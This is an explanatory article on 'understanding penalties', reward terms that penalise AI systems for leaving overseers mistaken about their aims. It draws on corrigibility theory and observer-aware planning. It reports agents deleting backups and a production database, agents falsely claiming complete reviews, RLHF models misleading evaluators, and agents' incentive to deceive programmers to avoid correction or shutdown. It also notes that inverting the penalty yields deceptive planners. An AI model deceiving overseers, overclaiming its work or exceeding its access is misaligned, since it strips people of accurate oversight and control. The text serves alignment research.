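# Penalising AI systems for leaving people mistaken about their aims

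## What the penalty is meant to prevent

An understanding penalty is a term that developers would subtract from an AI system's reward in proportion to how wrong people are about the system's aims or methods. The idea is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Ordinary performance metrics measure whether a system completes its task, so they miss cases where it does so, perhaps very well, while the people responsible for it are mistaken about what it was doing.

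Suppose a company tells an AI agent (a model that runs commands on a computer as well as writing text) to cut its storage costs. The agent finds that old backups take up most of the space, deletes them, and reports at the end of the week that the bill has fallen by 40 per cent. Everything the agent has told its supervisor is true, but she has seen storage clean-ups before and assumes that it is removing duplicate files, so she tells it to carry on.

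The case is invented, but similar ones have happened. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 76 of them, the agent pursued a different goal from the one its user had set, and one such agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a case from April 2026 in which a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider. That agent then admitted what it had done, so the company's founder knew the data was gone, whereas the storage supervisor in the invented case doesn't.

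She is wrong about the world, because she thinks the company could restore last spring's accounts. She is wrong about the agent's method, meaning the steps and side effects by which it pursues its aim, because she thinks it deletes duplicates. She is also wrong about its aim, meaning the outcome its behaviour steers towards, which may differ from the task she gave it. She thinks the agent is saving money without giving up anything the company needs, when it is only lowering the bill.

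The supervisor can make one of these errors without the others. If she and the agent both believe that a second provider holds copies, but that provider went bankrupt in January, both are wrong about the world, though she may still be right about the agent. If she reads a log of the deletions, she is no longer wrong about the method, but she may blame the deletions on clumsiness and go on trusting the agent's aim. That would probably be the most serious mistake, because she uses her view of the aim to predict what the agent will do next month with the audit records. An understanding penalty covers errors about aim and method. It sensibly leaves out most errors about the world, because an agent that had to correct every false belief its supervisor held would have no time for its storage work.

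A good instruction does not protect against this. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as principal investigator, distinguishes operator error, where someone enters the wrong goal, from operator ignorance, where someone enters "cure cancer" and the system starts kidnapping test subjects. The storage supervisor's case is one of ignorance, because there was nothing wrong with wanting a smaller bill.

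### The formula

Reward is a number that scores what a system has done. A policy is the rule that turns what the system observes into what it does next; in a language model, the network's weights hold that rule. Training adjusts the policy, over a great many attempts, so that it earns more reward. The proposal changes the number that training pushes up:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda E$$

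Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the task reward, which in the storage case is the money saved. $E$ is the belief error, which measures how far a person's beliefs are from the truth on a stated set of questions, such as "which files is the agent deleting?" or "would it delete the only copy of something?". The weight $\lambda$ sets how much task reward the system loses for each unit of belief error. Setting $\lambda = 0$ restores the old objective. If $\lambda$ is very large, the best policy may be to avoid doing anything that someone could misunderstand, which would make the system safe but useless.

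A made-up example illustrates how the penalty term should work. Suppose deleting the backups saves 100, removing duplicates saves 60, and announcing the deletion beforehand saves nothing because the supervisor forbids it. Without a penalty, quiet deletion scores highest. If quiet deletion leaves the supervisor with a belief error of 1 and openly removing duplicates leaves her with none, the penalty lowers the score for quiet deletion to $100 - \lambda$. Removing duplicates still scores 60, which is higher when $\lambda$ exceeds 40.

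The formula has no term for backups. The penalty makes the deletion unattractive only because the supervisor would stop it if she knew. If she didn't object, the agent could announce the deletion and still get the full 100. So the penalty can't replace good judgement in the people overseeing the system, and at best gives them accurate information to base it on.

Almost all the difficulty in the proposal lies in computing $E$, which requires knowing the true answers. A log of commands may supply them for the agent's method, but there is no such log for its aim, and a developer who could confidently write down the true aim would have much less need of the penalty. Developers must also decide whose beliefs to include in the sum. The supervisor reads one report a week, an auditor might read every command, and the customers whose records were in those backups read nothing. Training also takes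 far more attempts than any person could watch, so developers would probably replace the person with an observer model, which is an assumed rule for how someone watching the system forms beliefs about its aim from what they see.

Belief error also needs a baseline. If the supervisor was already convinced that storage agents only ever remove duplicates, should the agent be penalised for that? One could compare her error with what it was before the report, or with what it would have been had the agent done nothing. Penalties for side effects raise the same difficulty. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a proposal that measures a system's impact against a "null policy". It notes that an agent told to build a house might lower its measured impact by building it and then keeping the owner out. Someone also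 has to decide which influences on belief count. The agent's report changes what the supervisor thinks, but so does a deletion she happens to see. So would a discreet complaint that got her moved to another department and replaced by someone less curious.

### Why people end up mistaken by default

Training can produce a misleading system even if nobody intends it. It raises whatever score the graders give, and graders mostly see results or a report of them. Whenever a mistaken grader gives a higher score than an informed one would, training reinforces the behaviour that caused the mistake. If the company scores the storage agent on the bill alone, the agent loses the whole saving by being candid. The effect is the same if the company scores it on the supervisor's approval, because she approves of what she thinks the agent is doing.

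*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest experiment on this point. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on human ratings or an automatic imitation of them. Subjects had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. In one question-answering set-up, the share of wrong answers that subjects accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write partly wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. The models were small by current standards, and the subjects' errors were about whether answers were correct, so the experiment is not direct evidence about aims. It does show that ordinary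 training can teach models to mislead people without any instruction to do so.

The evidence on errors about method is newer and covers much stronger models. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in whole. The prompts were neutral and asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review. The researchers then checked the agents' action records, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent had not read from every file. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a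 complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read from every file.

Those rates are for long, tedious reviews, where one would expect the problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8 per cent of a collection of real coding sessions. The figures are compatible because the smaller one counts only severe cases, across sessions of every kind.

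Some of this may be error about aim. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes agents that skip the harder parts of a job and report it as finished. Greenblatt suspects a general drive towards apparent success, and mainly blames the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If that is right, a user who believes the agent is trying to finish the work is mistaken about its aim as well as its method. But Greenblatt acknowledges that the diagnosis is speculative, and a user who sees only the report can't tell this agent from a sloppy one.

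### Corrigibility

The worry predates language-model agents and was first raised in arguments about capable agents in general. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They say such a system should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least tell someone. It should also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

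The second condition is difficult to meet because an agent can benefit from its programmers' mistaken beliefs about its goals. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function $U$, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, but its programmers meant to give it a different one, $U^*$. If they notice, they will replace $U$ with $U^*$. A future in which the agent pursues $U^*$ scores badly under $U$, so the agent does better by $U$ if the programmers keep believing that $U = U^*$. This holds for almost any goal, even if the agent does not value secrecy itself.

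Soares and colleagues work this out for an agent with a shutdown button, and their algebra gives the exact point at which deceiving people pays. Suppose that a deceptive action costs the agent $\chi$ compared with the honest default, and raises by $\delta$ the chance that nobody presses the button. Let $v$ be the value to the agent of running on after the deception, $c$ the value of shutting down, and $p$ the chance that the honest agent keeps running anyway. Deception pays when

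$$\delta\,(v - c) > p\,\chi$$

An understanding penalty would add $\lambda\,\Delta E$ to the right-hand side, where $\Delta E$ is the extra belief error that the deception causes. This discourages deception without changing the left-hand side, which represents the reason to deceive.

Soares and colleagues' main objection to penalty terms is that an agent with a reason to mislead and a penalty for "deception" will search for exotic ways of shaping its programmers' beliefs that fall outside the definition. Even if the search fails, they argue, building a machine that runs it is already a mistake. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They recommend building an agent that has no incentive to deceive, rather than one that has the incentive but is deterred from acting on it.

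The last of the eight topics in MIRI's 2016 agenda is how to design systems without default incentives to manipulate and deceive their operators. In it, Taylor and colleagues observe that a learning system which knows its programmers would repair a faulty objective has a natural incentive to hide the fault. The agenda also includes something close to an understanding penalty, under the heading of informed oversight. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had suggested training a system to produce each action together with a report that helps an overseer judge it, and rewarding the report for being informative even when it leads the overseer to reject the action. A system that writes stories, for instance, would have to list the works it had copied from. Nobody knew what form of report would be open-ended enough to expose an offence that the designers had not thought of.

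Christiano later used the word corrigibility much more broadly. In a 2017 post, also called *Corrigibility*, he wrote that AI systems should help people remain "informed about the AI's behavior" and avoid unpleasant surprises. (Max Harms's later proposal, *CAST*, likewise treats transparency as a consequence of corrigibility.) Christiano was also more hopeful than the MIRI researchers. He thought that predicting whether a plan would mislead somebody is fairly easy compared with devising a deceptive plan, so an agent that acts on its overseer's present wishes should manage not to mislead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, thought this a very human-centred idea of what is easy. Greenblatt's experience with agents gives Christiano some support on small matters. When asked outright whether it had followed all its instructions, the model would typically say at once that it had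 not, so its failure to report this doesn't seem to come from an inability to tell.

The toaster objection weakens the case for the penalty less than it might seem, though it still has some force. It is strongest against a penalty on acts that meet some definition of deception. An understanding penalty needs no such definition, because it penalises the false belief however the belief arose. The agent's search for exotic workarounds would then have to get round the measurement of belief, which may or may not be harder. The objection also assumes that the agent's aim is already fixed when the penalty arrives. A penalty present throughout training might instead affect which aims develop, and the objection doesn't show whether the result would be candour or better concealment. The preferred alternative to a penalty also did not exist in 2015. Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference,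 a technique that compensates the agent so that it gains nothing by preventing shutdown. They showed that such an agent would not give up any utility, however little, to keep its shutdown mechanism working, and they concluded that the problem was wide open.

### Deception, manipulation and honest failure

Deception, in the everyday sense that later formal work makes precise, means intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. Whether a language model intends anything is a hard question, and some researchers avoid it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth, which does not require the system to literally have beliefs or goals. Manipulation is influencing what someone believes or wants by illegitimate means. It can be done using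 only true statements, and people disagree about which means are illegitimate.

The storage agent could leave its supervisor with the same misunderstanding in any of these ways. It might write "removed duplicates" when it knows that is false. It might send only the savings figure, which is accurate, an hour before her budget meeting, when she is sure not to ask for details. Or it might, in good faith, list every deleted backup by its identifier in an appendix, when she can't tell a backup's identifier from any other.

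Records of real agents contain a similar mixture. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how an agent reacted to damage it had caused, 68 per cent carried on as if nothing were wrong, 21 per cent recognised the harm and apologised, and 11 per cent lied. They interpret the first group as mostly unaware of the damage, and one agent erased a file and then announced that no problems had occurred. The proportions are rough because people choose which disasters to post about. *DecepEval* (2026), which gave agents incentives to overstate their progress, found that the agents more commonly recognised the true state of the work and selectively withheld it.

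An understanding penalty treats all of these the same, since $E$ measures the supervisor's beliefs, not the agent's intent. Developers can therefore use it without settling what a model intends, and it somewhat discourages honest but muddled explanations as well as lies. However, it also penalises a candid agent when its supervisor is inattentive. Worse, it doesn't penalise manipulation that leaves someone with a true belief, so an agent that bullied its supervisor into an accurate view of its aims would get a perfect score.

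## Writing the penalty on an observer's belief about the agent's goal

Researchers in robotics and automated planning have worked out the belief error $E$ in full for one narrow case, in which an agent has a single goal from a short list and an observer tries to infer that goal by watching it act. For example, a driverless car whose goal is to stop at a crossing can brake late, which is efficient, or brake early, which is useful only because it lets the pedestrian tell that the car is going to stop.

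Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, built a general model of such problems, the observer-aware Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step in a world partly governed by chance. The observer-aware version has these parts:

- $S$, the states the world can be in, including a starting state
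- $A$, the actions open to the agent
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
- $\gamma$, a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less
- $\Theta$, a finite list of "types", usually the goals the agent might have, of which $\theta^*$ is the true one
- $B$, a function that turns the history so far (every state and action) into the observer's belief $b$, which gives each type a probability
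- $R(s,a,b)$, a reward that depends on the state, the action and that belief

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total over its planning horizon $H$, where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t R\big(s_t,a_t,B(h_t)\big)\right]$$

Unlike in the ordinary model, how the agent reached its present state matters here, because observers who saw different routes may believe different things. The observer model $B$ is the agent's assumption about the pedestrian, made without asking the pedestrian.

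The understanding penalty fits straight into this reward, with the belief error written as a function of $b$:

$$E(b) = -\ln b(\theta^*)$$

This $E$ is zero when the observer is sure of the true goal, and it grows without limit as the observer becomes sure of something else. In their experiments, Miura and Zilberstein instead use the Euclidean distance between $b$ and a belief that gives the true goal probability 1. The choice matters most for observers who are confidently wrong. Suppose there are two goals and the observer's belief in the true one rises from 1 to 10 per cent. The logarithmic penalty halves, from 4.6 to 2.3, but the distance only falls from 1.40 to 1.27. The storage supervisor is about that confident in the wrong goal, so I expect the logarithm to give her agent a stronger incentive to start correcting her.

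### How a single step changes the belief

The model leaves $B$ open, but the usual choice is an observer who follows Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta)=\frac{T_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}T_{\theta'}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\,\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t,\theta')\,b_t(\theta')}$$

Here $\hat\pi(a\mid s,\theta)$ is how likely the observer thinks action $a$ would be if the goal were $\theta$. If the world works the same way whatever the goal, the $T$ terms cancel, and belief in a goal rises or falls according to how likely the observer thought the action was under that goal.

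For $\hat\pi$, Miura and Zilberstein borrow a model from the psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who found in 2009 that people's ratings of an agent's possible goals correlate well with a Bayesian calculation. It treats the agent as noisily rational, so that it usually makes good moves and sometimes makes bad ones:

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s,\theta)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,Q^*_\theta(s,a)\big)$$

$Q^*_\theta(s,a)$ is the total reward an agent with goal $\theta$ could expect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and acted perfectly afterwards. The number $\beta$ sets how rational the observer takes the agent to be. At $\beta=0$ the observer expects random actions and learns nothing from them. At a very high $\beta$, one clumsy action would convince the observer that the agent has a different goal.

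Their maze has two possible goals, A and B. The agent can stay put or move in any of eight directions, and it sometimes veers off course. With $\beta=1$, the probability of heading south from the start is about 0.08 if the goal is A and about 0.05 if it is B. If the observer begins with even odds and sees the agent head south, belief in A becomes

$$b(A)=\frac{0.5\times0.08}{0.5\times0.08+0.5\times0.05}\approx0.62$$

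and the penalty $-\ln b(A)$ falls from 0.69 to 0.49. Each further step that favours A by the same 8 to 5 multiplies the odds by 1.6, so three such steps would bring the belief to 0.80 and the penalty to 0.22. The agent pays the penalty at every step, which makes early clarity worth more than late clarity. Ignoring discounting, a reduction of 0.21 that lasts for ten steps is worth about $2\lambda$, and the agent will accept any detour that costs less than that.

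Moving south is a detour for both goals, and the agent does it only because it is worse for B than for the other goal.

### What clarity costs

Miura and Zilberstein also describe a robot that stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. The best plan is the one expected to take the fewest actions, and one time in ten a block falls on the table when the robot tries to put it down. If the goal is ARMS, the best plan starts by unstacking S, but so does a best plan for RAMS, so the observer learns nothing from that move. The most legible policy starts by putting R on top of A instead. RAMS then takes more actions to spell than ARMS, so the observer can tell the two goals apart sooner, but the robot gives up the efficient plan.

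An agent can go much further out of its way to show its goal when it is partly hidden. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extended the model to observers who see only some of what happens. In one of the paper's mazes, the observer could see the agent only when it crossed a single row of cells. An agent planning for legibility went to the visible cell that best indicated its goal, stepped out of sight, and came back several times before finishing the journey. When the goal was the middle one of three, this lengthened the journey from 11 moves to 18, at a penalty of 0.01 per move. The behaviour is odd but correct by the formula, since every sighting adds evidence and a long hidden stretch lay ahead. The agent did not do this when the remaining path was short.

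These agents take detours because movement is their only way of communicating. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein (2024) let the agent send a message with each action and score it on a weighted average of task reward and belief reward. Sending a message usually lowers the agent's reward. In their example, the agent is heading for C, one of five goals with different colours and shapes. It moves north-east, which makes B and D unlikely, then sends "green", which makes E unlikely, and finally "square", which leaves C. If it had sent "green" at the start, the observer would still have been considering D. In the observer model, messages are true with one fixed probability and false with another, whatever the agent stands to gain from them. That assumption is reasonable for a recycling robot that labels its bins, but it would be strange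 for the storage agent's weekly report.

### Legibility, explicability and predictability

People can make sense of an agent in more than one way, and the planning literature has a measure for each. Legibility is how strongly behaviour points an observer to the true goal. Explicability is how well behaviour fits something the observer already thinks the agent might be doing. Predictability is how easily the observer can guess what the agent will do next. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, express all three as probabilities in one observer's head:

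$$\begin{aligned}\text{legibility}&\propto P(\theta^*\mid\tau)\\ \text{explicability}&\propto 1-P(\mathcal{M}_0\mid\tau)\\ \text{predictability}&\propto P(\tau'\mid\tau)\end{aligned}$$

Here $\tau$ is the behaviour so far, $\tau'$ is what the agent will actually do next, and $\mathcal{M}_0$ is the hypothesis that the agent is none of the things the observer had in mind. To plan with a measure, one adds up the shortfall at each step, weighted by how much that step matters. Legibility normally puts the most weight on early steps, because it doesn't help observers if the goal becomes obvious only when the agent reaches it.

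Earlier work defined explicability as closeness to a plan the observer expects. The new definition gives the same ranking if the observer has only one explicit idea of the agent and assumes the agent is noisily rational. The score then falls as $e^{-\beta(C(\tau)-C(\tau^*))}$, where $C(\tau)$ is the cost of what the agent did and $C(\tau^*)$ is the cost of the best plan.

The measures conflict even in simple settings. Sreedharan and colleagues use an office robot that may be delivering coffee or mail, can move only down, left or right, and never revisits a square. A route that is efficient for both errands is explicable, but it doesn't reveal which errand the robot is on. A slightly different route is just as efficient for coffee but less efficient for mail, so it is also legible. Another route is inefficient for both errands and puzzles the observer, but it leads into a corridor with only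 one sensible way out, so the next moves are easy to predict.

Only legibility requires the observer to be right about the goal. The storage supervisor expects clean-ups to delete files, so she finds it perfectly explicable when an agent deletes backups every Friday night. By the third Friday, the behaviour is predictable too. She could still assign almost no probability to the agent's true aim. A developer who rewarded explicability or predictability would therefore reward the agent for leaving her mistake uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that when the agent's real model is missing from the observer's list, explicable behaviour reinforces a false belief and might be called a white lie.

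Rewarding predictability can also fail in a stranger way. Lepers and colleagues rewarded an agent whenever the observer correctly guessed its next action, in a maze where most cells were hidden. The agent went to a dead end and moved down forever. The observer thought it was somewhere else but correctly predicted "down" every time. Adding an ordinary travel penalty fixed this.

### The unknown agent

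The hypothesis $\mathcal{M}_0$ fixes a fault in the older definition of legibility. Bayes' rule divides all the observer's belief among the listed goals, so a goal can receive most of it merely by being less implausible than the others. If the office robot took an absurdly roundabout route that happened to make the mail unreachable, the route would count as excellent evidence for coffee under the old formula, whereas a real floor manager would probably conclude that the robot had broken down.

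Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, therefore added an unknown agent to the list. It has a low prior probability and acts at random, so it gives every behaviour a small but equal chance. The maze shows what difference this makes. A random agent choosing among nine actions heads south about 11 per cent of the time, which is more often than an agent heading for A (8 per cent) or B (5 per cent). Suppose the observer starts with 45 per cent on each goal and 10 per cent on the unknown agent, and that these probabilities stay the same at every step:

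| Steps south | Belief in A, goals only | Belief in A, with unknown agent | Belief in unknown agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

A short detour still helps, but by the fifth step the observer mostly thinks the agent is malfunctioning, and belief in A has fallen back to its starting level. Miura and Zilberstein found the same thing in their maze, where the agent made a smaller detour when they combined legibility with explicability. Sreedharan and colleagues conclude more generally that inexplicable plans are also illegible.

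They tested three predictions on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. One was that a route should seem more surprising if the robot ignored more good alternatives. On two nearly identical maps, 22 participants rated their surprise at 8.2 out of 10 for the map with more alternatives and 7.6 for the other ($p=0.04$). Another prediction was that a route that fits two goals should be as surprising as a route that fits one. Average surprise was 2.2 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale ($p=0.4$), which is consistent with the prediction, but groups of 32 and 31 people are too small to establish that there is no difference.

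The study of roundabout routes had the clearest result. Participants saw part of a robot's route and guessed its goal. In one version, the robot took an inexplicable path that ruled out the mail. The older formula would have pointed firmly to coffee, but 27 of 30 participants answered that the robot's goal was neither coffee nor mail. When the robot took an explicable path, 28 of 31 correctly said coffee. This is good evidence that people consider goals that aren't on the list. However, the researchers had told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and had put a plant and a bin in the picture. People plainly use the unknown hypothesis when someone offers it to them, but the storage supervisor has had no such hint, and another explanation hasn't occurred to her.

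### Versions built into learning

The work described so far is on planning, where the agent knows the rules of its world and uses them to choose its actions in advance. Several groups have added similar terms to reinforcement learning, though in small simulated worlds that are very different from the setting in which a language model is trained.

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, adjust an agent after it has learned its task. The agent scores each action by its usual value plus a bonus for pointing to the right policy:

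$$Q_{\text{leg}}(\pi_R,s,a)=Q_R(\pi_R,s,a)+\alpha\log P^H_R(\pi_R\mid a,s)$$

$\pi_R$ is the policy the agent is really following, $P^H_R$ is its model of the observer, and $\alpha$ plays the part of $\lambda$. Their test world was a series of tunnels containing obstacles and patches of four colours. The agent earned reward for walking on its own colour and gained nothing from the others, so the bonus should have made it keep off them. It did:

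| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer model's belief in the true policy | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Share of available reward collected | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Tunnels completed without a crash | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

With four candidate policies, guessing would give 0.25, so the unmodified agent's individual steps revealed almost nothing. Most of the improvement came by $\alpha=1$, and raising $\alpha$ further mainly caused crashes. Persiani and Hellström describe the losses as noticeable only at high weights, which seems generous, since crashes had already risen from 1 to 5 per cent at the lowest weight they tried. The study had no human participants, and its simulated observer used the agent's own value function, so it understood the agent about as well as any observer could.

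*The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) later set this in a wider scheme. The agent uses a copy of its own decision model to represent the observer, and a single measure of divergence between the two gives legibility when applied to goals and predictability when applied to plans. The scheme also covers speech. In a user study, people guessed a robot's intention much faster when it announced its most informative actions first than when it described the plan in order. The most informative actions were usually those that directly brought about the goal. The storage agent would therefore mention the deleted backups before the housekeeping.

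Better evidence about people comes from Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, who ran experiments with about 1,000 participants in grid games. They began by recording how people play. A neural network trained on the recordings predicted 79 per cent of people's moves in the test data, whereas assuming that people take the shortest path predicted only 45 per cent. They then trained agents with a bonus proportional to $\log\pi(a\mid s,g)$, the log-likelihood of the action given the goal under a model of what the observer expects. (They call the resulting behaviour explicable, but the test was whether people could identify the true goal, which is legibility.)

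To test those agents, 300 people watched between four and eight moves and guessed which of two goals the agent was heading for. Without the bonus, they were right 55 to 60 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance. The bonus raised accuracy significantly. It worked best when the observer model assumed that agents move the way people do, so that model's realism matters at least as much as having a bonus.

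But the better observer model was still not very accurate. In a simpler version of the game, Yu and colleagues compared each model's guesses with people's answers. A model that assumed optimal agents agreed with people 50 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the model learned from human play. With two goals to choose from, 58 per cent agreement is a weak basis for a penalty on any one person's belief. A trained agent can evidently make its goal clearer on average even when its estimate of a particular observer's belief is little better than a guess.

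Their last experiment paired 400 people with different agents in a game where both players had to reach matching goals without talking. The best partner had trained with simulated humans who infer goals from behaviour. In one layout it moved up at the start to signal that it was going for the star, and 10 of 12 people followed. An agent trained only with copies of itself moved down, and 5 of 13 people ended up at the same goal as their partner. The successful agent needed no separate bonus for being understood, because in a cooperative game it earned more whenever its partner read it correctly. Under oversight, an agent often has the opposite incentive, as the storage agent did.

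Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use something very close to the understanding penalty, with other artificial agents as the observers. Their objective subtracts a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the observers' estimated belief and the true goal. They write the two distributions in an order that would make the penalty infinite whenever the observer had any doubt. In the other order it is exactly $-\ln b(\theta^*)$. In practice the agent receives a bonus for each reduction in the divergence:

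$$\tilde r_t = r_t+\beta\,\big(D_t-D_{t+1}\big)$$

$D_t$ and $D_{t+1}$ are the divergences before and after the action, and $\beta$ is now the weight on legibility, not the observer's rationality parameter.

In Liu and colleagues' main test, a leader knew which of four exits to head for and a follower had to work it out. Without the bonus, the follower guessed correctly in fewer than 70 per cent of episodes and took nearly half the journey to do so. As the bonus's weight rose, accuracy approached 100 per cent and the time needed almost halved. With a weight of 0.01, the pair scored 0.89, against 0.54 for the best of the standard algorithms tested. That gap somewhat overstates the bonus's benefit, because the standard algorithms had no component for inferring goals. When the researchers compared otherwise identical systems with and without the bonus, the gains were smaller. Success went from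 15 to 20 per cent with one learning method and rose by 10 per cent with another. A weight of 0.1 made performance much worse, because the leader focused on signalling and neglected the exit.

The follower also learned the true exit at the end of every episode and used it to update how it read the leader. No supervisor has this advantage. Someone who oversees a storage agent isn't told at the end of the week what the agent's goal really was.

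### What the model takes for granted

Exact solutions are impractical for large problems. Miura and Zilberstein proved that planning against a Bayesian observer over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof starts from a logical puzzle in which the agent sets some true-or-false variables and chance sets the others. Whenever a variable is set to false, the observer's belief in a matching type drops to zero. The final belief therefore records every choice, so a reward based on that belief can depend on whether the puzzle comes out true. Solving the planning problem would then solve the puzzle, and such puzzles are known to be PSPACE-complete.

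This is probably the least troubling of the limits, partly because reinforcement learning doesn't look for exact solutions. Their exact search ran out of time or memory on the legible maze, but a method based on random sampling improved on the ordinary policy wherever there was room to improve. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) has since provided approximate methods with guarantees. Lepers and colleagues showed that hiding part of the world from the observer leaves the problem in the same complexity class.

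The assumption of an unsuspecting observer is a more serious problem. The standard model describes someone watching an agent that doesn't know it is being watched, but here the agent chooses its steps with the observer in mind. Miura and Zilberstein point out that an agent that wants X might walk towards Y to mislead its observer, but an observer who suspects the trick will infer X. One can build this suspicion into $B$, but then the agent has to model an observer who is modelling the agent's model of the observer, and there is no obvious place to stop. Suspicion also harms honest agents, because a supervisor who thinks the agent is acting to mislead has good reason to ignore a helpful detour that a dishonest agent could also make. On the other hand, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people who know an agent is trying to be clear may forgive a roundabout route, since they can read it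 as a message.

Her suspicion would be reasonable, because the same mathematics produces deceptive agents. Changing $P(\theta^*\mid\tau)$ to $-P(\theta^*\mid\tau)$, with the rest of the model left as it is, makes the planner look for behaviour that lowers the observer's belief in the true goal. Rewarding the entropy of the belief, a measure of how spread out it is, makes the planner keep the observer uncertain. The observer in the model can't tell which version is running. A developer who accurately models what supervisors will believe, in order to inform them, has also built most of what an agent would need to mislead them.

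The penalty can have the opposite of its intended effect even if nobody changes its sign. In all of these studies, the researchers chose the agent's goal, so they could enter $\theta^*$ in the formula. They also wrote the list $\Theta$. If "lower the bill whatever the company loses" isn't on the storage agent's list, no behaviour can raise anybody's belief in it. Nobody can look up the true goal of a trained neural network, so its developers may be tempted to enter the goal they meant it to have. If the network has in fact learned a different goal, the term $-\ln b(\theta^*)$ falls as the supervisor becomes more convinced that the system shares her goal, so training would reward the system for deceiving her.

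## Establishing what the system is actually trying to do

To score the storage supervisor's beliefs about the agent's aim, developers must choose what to count as its true aim. They could use the task they assigned, which was to save money without losing anything the company needs. They could use the goal that best fits the agent's behaviour, which seems to be lowering the bill regardless of what the company loses. Or they could examine the network and use whatever goal its internal states seem to represent, which might be one nobody had considered, such as producing a report that looks like success.

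Suppose the supervisor gives these aims probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 per cent. The agent then sends her a clear list of the backups it deleted, and her probabilities move to 20, 75 and 5 per cent. The logarithmic penalty changes as follows:

| Aim entered as the truth | Penalty before the list | Penalty after the list |
|---|---|---|
| Save money and lose nothing the company needs | 0.11 | 1.61 |
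| Lower the bill at any price | 2.53 | 0.29 |
| Produce a report that looks like success | 3.91 | 3.00 |

Training punishes the agent for sending the list if the developers enter the assigned task, rewards it strongly if they enter the goal that fits its behaviour, and rewards it a little if they enter the last aim.

### Evidence from behaviour and from inside the network

These aims can differ even in a toy problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, move to a goal square on a grid it could see in full. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted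 moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67 per cent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids with no key. The assigned task was only to reach the square, but a goal fitted to this behaviour would put some value on keys. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

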